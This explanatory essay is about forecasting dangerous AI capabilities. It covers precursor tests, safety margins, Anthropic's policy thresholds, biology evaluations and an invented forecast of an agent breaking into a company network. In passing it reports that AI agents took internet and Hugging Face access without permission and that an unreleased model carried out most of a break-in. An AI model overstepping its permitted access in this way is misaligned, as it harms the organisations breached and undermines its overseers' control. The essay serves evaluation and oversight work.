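Developers who wait for a model to show a dangerous ability may respond too late. Many therefore test for precursor capabilities, easier abilities that they expect to appear first. As long as models fail at the precursor, the developer assumes that a somewhat more capable model would still be safe, and it repeats the test before that assumption stops holding. This worked fairly well for The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, where Claude Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through about two months before Claude Mythos Preview finished it.

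Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers can't rely on a precursor ability to warn them of a dangerous one. The dangerous ability may follow so soon that it arrives before the next scheduled test. The same advance may produce both at once. Or the dangerous ability may come without the precursor, since AI systems don't have to acquire abilities in the order people expect.

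One example shows how a model could gain two abilities at once. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a security benchmark (bugs that let an attacker write past the end of a program's memory). In a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. If a developer had planned to take precautions at 30%, the model would already have been dangerous when the warning came.

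If time horizons grow steadily, the length of the warning depends on how many doublings separate the precursor from the danger. If the precursor appears at a horizon of 8 hours and the danger at 32, the warning lasts two doublings, or 8.6 months at METR's rate since 2023. A developer that tests every six months would have only 2.6 months left to respond if the precursor appeared just after a test. At the faster rate since 2024, the warning lasts 5.8 months, so the danger could arrive before the next test. Poor elicitation can also remove the warning. If testers see only a quarter of the model's real horizon, they will measure 8 hours when it has already reached 32.

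Developers can test more often, including during training, which helps when the gap is small. But rushing the tests makes them worse. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months and extended the interval to six in October 2024, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

Another response is to choose precursors that the dangerous task requires. An agent can't copy itself onto a server it can't get into, so the ability to get in can't appear after the ability to spread that way. But the two abilities can appear at the same time, and the agent may find a way to spread that doesn't require getting into servers. Testers can also give a model far more help than an attacker would have, so that an ability shows up in the test before the model can use it unaided. That would have worked for GPT-4 Turbo, but only if the testers had thought of something like Naptime.

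Barnett and Thiergart concede that a developer could catch a sudden jump in an ability people might misuse by testing the finished model thoroughly before release. Such testing doesn't help if the model itself is the threat, because the model could do harm during training or internal use. Their point has looked stronger since the summer of 2026, when most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

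The record so far is mixed, since partial progress gave very little warning before models solved Zero Energy. Developers have good reason to prepare when a precursor appears, but much less reason to relax when none does. Barnett and Thiergart similarly conclude that a test can mark the latest point at which to act but should never be the only trigger.

### How big should the safety margin be?

Because warnings may come late, developers can act well before a model reaches the dangerous level. METR's example protocol (2024) calls for a continuous, evenly spaced measure of dangerous capability instead of a single pass mark, so that developers can fit trends to it and state their safety margin in the same units. They should choose the measure in advance, and outsiders should be able to check it. METR recommends a margin because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests,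 and outsiders may improve it if they steal the weights.

In terms of time horizons, a developer can afford to wait until the next test if

h × g × 2^(D/T) < H

Here h is the measured horizon, g is the factor by which better elicitation could raise it, D is the number of days until the next test is finished and precautions are in place, T is the doubling time, and H is the dangerous horizon. The table shows the highest measured horizon at which waiting is safe if H is 32 hours and g is 4.

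| Time until the next test and response | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 3 months | 4.9 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 6 months | 3.0 hours | 1.9 hours |

With a six-month wait and the slower doubling time, the developer has to act once the horizon passes three hours. Using the same slope of METR's curve as in earlier examples, an agent with that horizon would still fail about nine out of ten 32-hour tasks. A manager looking at those results could easily think the precautions were premature.

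Margins are easier to write into a policy than to measure. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required a "6x scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning while the model was still a sixfold scale-up away from danger. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. Some of its tests also left out basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly at the time. A margin calculated from steady growth doesn't cover a sudden jump, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its case that misalignment risk is low.

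### What happens when a model falls short of a threshold?

Many developers now have safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is one of the most detailed. It defines thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and the automation of research.

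If a model falls short of a threshold, Anthropic doesn't have to add the precautions planned for that threshold, but it still has to keep reassessing the model. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report on all its publicly available models, with its evidence and its view on whether any has crossed a threshold. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

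Anthropic doesn't specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks doing so is impossible at the current stage of AI development. It has also weakened its commitments about what it will do once a model crosses one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to taking some measures alone that it now only recommends for the whole industry.

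Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model above the threshold for automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for one. A model that Anthropic places just below a threshold may therefore get no outside review, even though a second opinion is most useful in close cases.

A result can fall very close to a threshold, as one did for automated research. Anthropic's threshold there is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI's own contribution. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97. The public version gave only "less than a factor of 2". METR's uncertainties are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

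On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 had met this threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned share offering, it announced that the threshold had been met, because of what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, since the policy counts a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". This is a sensible rule for a forecaster, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted.

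Developers can also treat a model as having crossed a threshold when they can't rule it out. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research at the time but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish without subjective judgements. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

At the end of November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, limit the speed of AI development, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check the forecasts that the public can't see.

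### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, does not mention expectations. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose expertise such a weapon would otherwise require. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion, with some uncertainty, about Mythos 5.1 in that model's *System Card* (2026).

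*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Teams used the model on two stand-in problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited barely relevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were.

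Poor judgement of this kind is a real failure with no obvious fix. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, but under METR's guidelines those failures would count as spurious, and testers should repair them. Anthropic mentions both problems, but the published results don't show how much higher the feasibility scores would have been if the software had worked.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, but he doubts the method. He expects somebody will eventually find a way around these weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also wants Anthropic to state what score would have crossed the threshold.

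His doubt seems justified. The time the model saves has grown quickly while feasibility remains low, so the two measures give different impressions of how close the danger is. Without a stated passing score, nobody can calculate a safety margin from either. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's earlier conclusion rested mostly on tests run with people, which are slow to repeat. But these tests measure judgement that a multiple-choice exam would miss, and the laboratory trial with novices showed how misleading exam scores can be.

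Anthropic also revised the threshold in May 2026, saying the change made it fit the threat better. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help. Because the threshold changed, forecasters should not compare how far models fell short of it before the revision with how far they fell short afterward.

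Anthropic's safeguards reduce the harm from misjudging whether a model has crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general public gets the model only as Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 places that model below CB-2 but describes expanded biology safeguards, similar to those the policy plans for models above the threshold. In effect, Anthropic is using these precautions as a safety margin because it can't measure how far a model is from the threshold.

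### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put most of the effort into defences outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A capable system can't do much without access, money or permission. They expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, which would slow its spread in high-stakes work.

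On misuse, they argue that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, because a phishing email may look like a marketing email. The main defences should therefore be email filters, browser warnings, well-maintained software and other protections at the point of attack. These also work against human attackers and models whose makers took no precautions. By the earlier formula, such a defence is worth buying at a lower p, because it prevents other losses too.

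The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence against the claim about power. OpenAI's agents reached the internet and Hugging Face's systems without permission, so a capable agent can sometimes take access it wasn't given. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, probably correctly, that better security would have stopped the agents.

Slow adoption also offers little protection inside AI companies, which use their own newest models before anyone else. Elsewhere, thousands of organisations have to improve their defences, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't. If hacking ability doubles every few months and defences take years to improve, defences won't keep up on their own. Learning from failures also works badly when the first harmful agent to succeed could cause a catastrophe.

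Some evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from AI, and Lambert saw little public sign of harm in the first month after a capable open-weight hacking model came out. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about defences holds even if they are wrong about how slowly AI will spread. Their argument supports work on defences much more strongly than it supports an end to model testing, because defenders need to know which abilities are coming and roughly when.

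### A forecast from ten failures

An invented case can illustrate a complete forecast. On 1 January 2027, testers run an agent ten times on a simulated company network. The agent uses the best model available and has to find and copy a protected database, which would take an expert about 320 hours, or eight working weeks. The network has automated security software but no human monitors. All ten runs fail. The forecaster then estimates when an agent will succeed in at least half of its runs.

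The forecaster starts by reading the transcripts. In three runs, the scaffold cut off a command that needed more time, so those runs are not evidence about the model. That leaves seven failures, none of which was a refusal. In five, the agent was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, at a different point each time. In the other two, it misread what it had found and gave up.

If the agent could succeed half the time in this setup, seven independent failures would happen less than 1% of the time, so the test is strong evidence that its success rate here is lower than that. But on similar tasks the agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, three doublings short of 320. With the same slope as before, it should succeed in only 14% of runs and fail all seven about a third of the time, so the failures roughly fit the trend.

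The seven failed runs make it more likely that the network contains an obstacle that agents won't overcome before 2029, even with longer horizons. Suppose a forecaster gave this an 8% chance before the test. Such an obstacle would certainly have made all seven runs fail, so by Bayes' rule the chance rises to 20%.

The forecaster next estimates the elicitation gap. Five runs ended when the tokens ran out, so a better setup would probably help. The forecaster gives a 30% chance that there is no gap, 50% that better elicitation would double the horizon, and 20% that it would quadruple it. For the trend, the forecaster weights METR's three doubling times at 30%, 60% and 10%, from slowest to fastest. The table shows how many months it would take for the horizon to reach 320 hours.

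| Elicitation gap | Doubling every 196.5 days (30%) | Every 130.8 days (60%) | Every 88.6 days (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (30%) | 19.4 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Twofold (50%) | 12.9 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Fourfold (20%) | 6.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

To get the probability for a given date, the forecaster multiplies the two weights for each cell, adds the results for the cells that fall before that date, and multiplies the total by 80%, the chance that there is no lasting obstacle. Three cells fall before 1 July 2027, with a total weight of 19%, so the probability for that date is 15%.

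A real break-in also requires an attacker who gets past the defences. The forecaster assumes that attackers need six months to get hold of such an agent, and that there is then a 70% chance that somebody makes 20 serious attempts on similar companies. Security staff stop nine out of ten runs that would otherwise work, so each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding. If the attempts were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The forecaster lowers this to 40% because many companies use the same security products. The chance of a break-in by a given date is then 28% (70% × 40%) of the chance that the agent existed six months earlier.

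| Date | An agent succeeds in half its runs | A real break-in of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | 15% | Under 1% |
| 1 January 2028 | 46% | 4% |
| 1 July 2028 | 73% | 13% |
| 1 January 2029 | 80% | 20% |

New observations would change these numbers, some of them a great deal. The next table applies Bayes' rule to ten more runs of the same model with a better scaffold and more tokens. It also shows how the numbers would change if new data settled the doubling time.

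| Observation | Success in half of runs by 1 July 2027 | By 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 15% | 46% |
| Four of the ten new runs succeed | 33% | 77% |
| All ten new runs fail | 2% | 10% |
| Horizons are doubling every 88.6 days | 56% | 80% |
| Horizons are doubling every 196.5 days | Under 1% | 16% |

The forecaster should ask for the new runs first, because they would take days or weeks, while settling the doubling time would take months. If all ten failed, the true change would probably be smaller than the table shows, because the runs might share a fault. The forecast for real break-ins would also change if someone released an open-weight model of similar ability, or if a test showed that human defenders catch far fewer than nine runs in ten.

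Most of the weights are guesses, and another forecaster would choose different ones. But if forecasters write their weights down, they can see whether they disagree about the model, the trend or the defences.

### What a report on a failed attempt should state

A forecaster can do this calculation only if the testers publish enough detail. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends publishing enough for others to run the same tests and compare scores. If the details are dangerous, developers can share them privately and publish a small, partly random selection with transcripts.

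METR's (2026) summary of its Mythos 5.2 tests is a good example to follow. METR discloses that it was not paid, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that the observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication.

Besides the details of the setup needed to estimate the elicitation gap, a report on a failed attempt should state:

- the task, what counted as success, and what result would have crossed the danger threshold, all fixed before the first run;
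- which version of the model the testers used, and when they ran it;
- how each run ended, with refusals, faults in the test, exhausted budgets and the agent's own mistakes counted separately;
- how far each run got, and whether the runs stopped in the same place;
- which defences the target had, and which a real target would have added;
- who ran the test, with what access, and who could edit or redact the results;
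- the probability that a later agent will succeed by a stated date, and when the testers will repeat the test.
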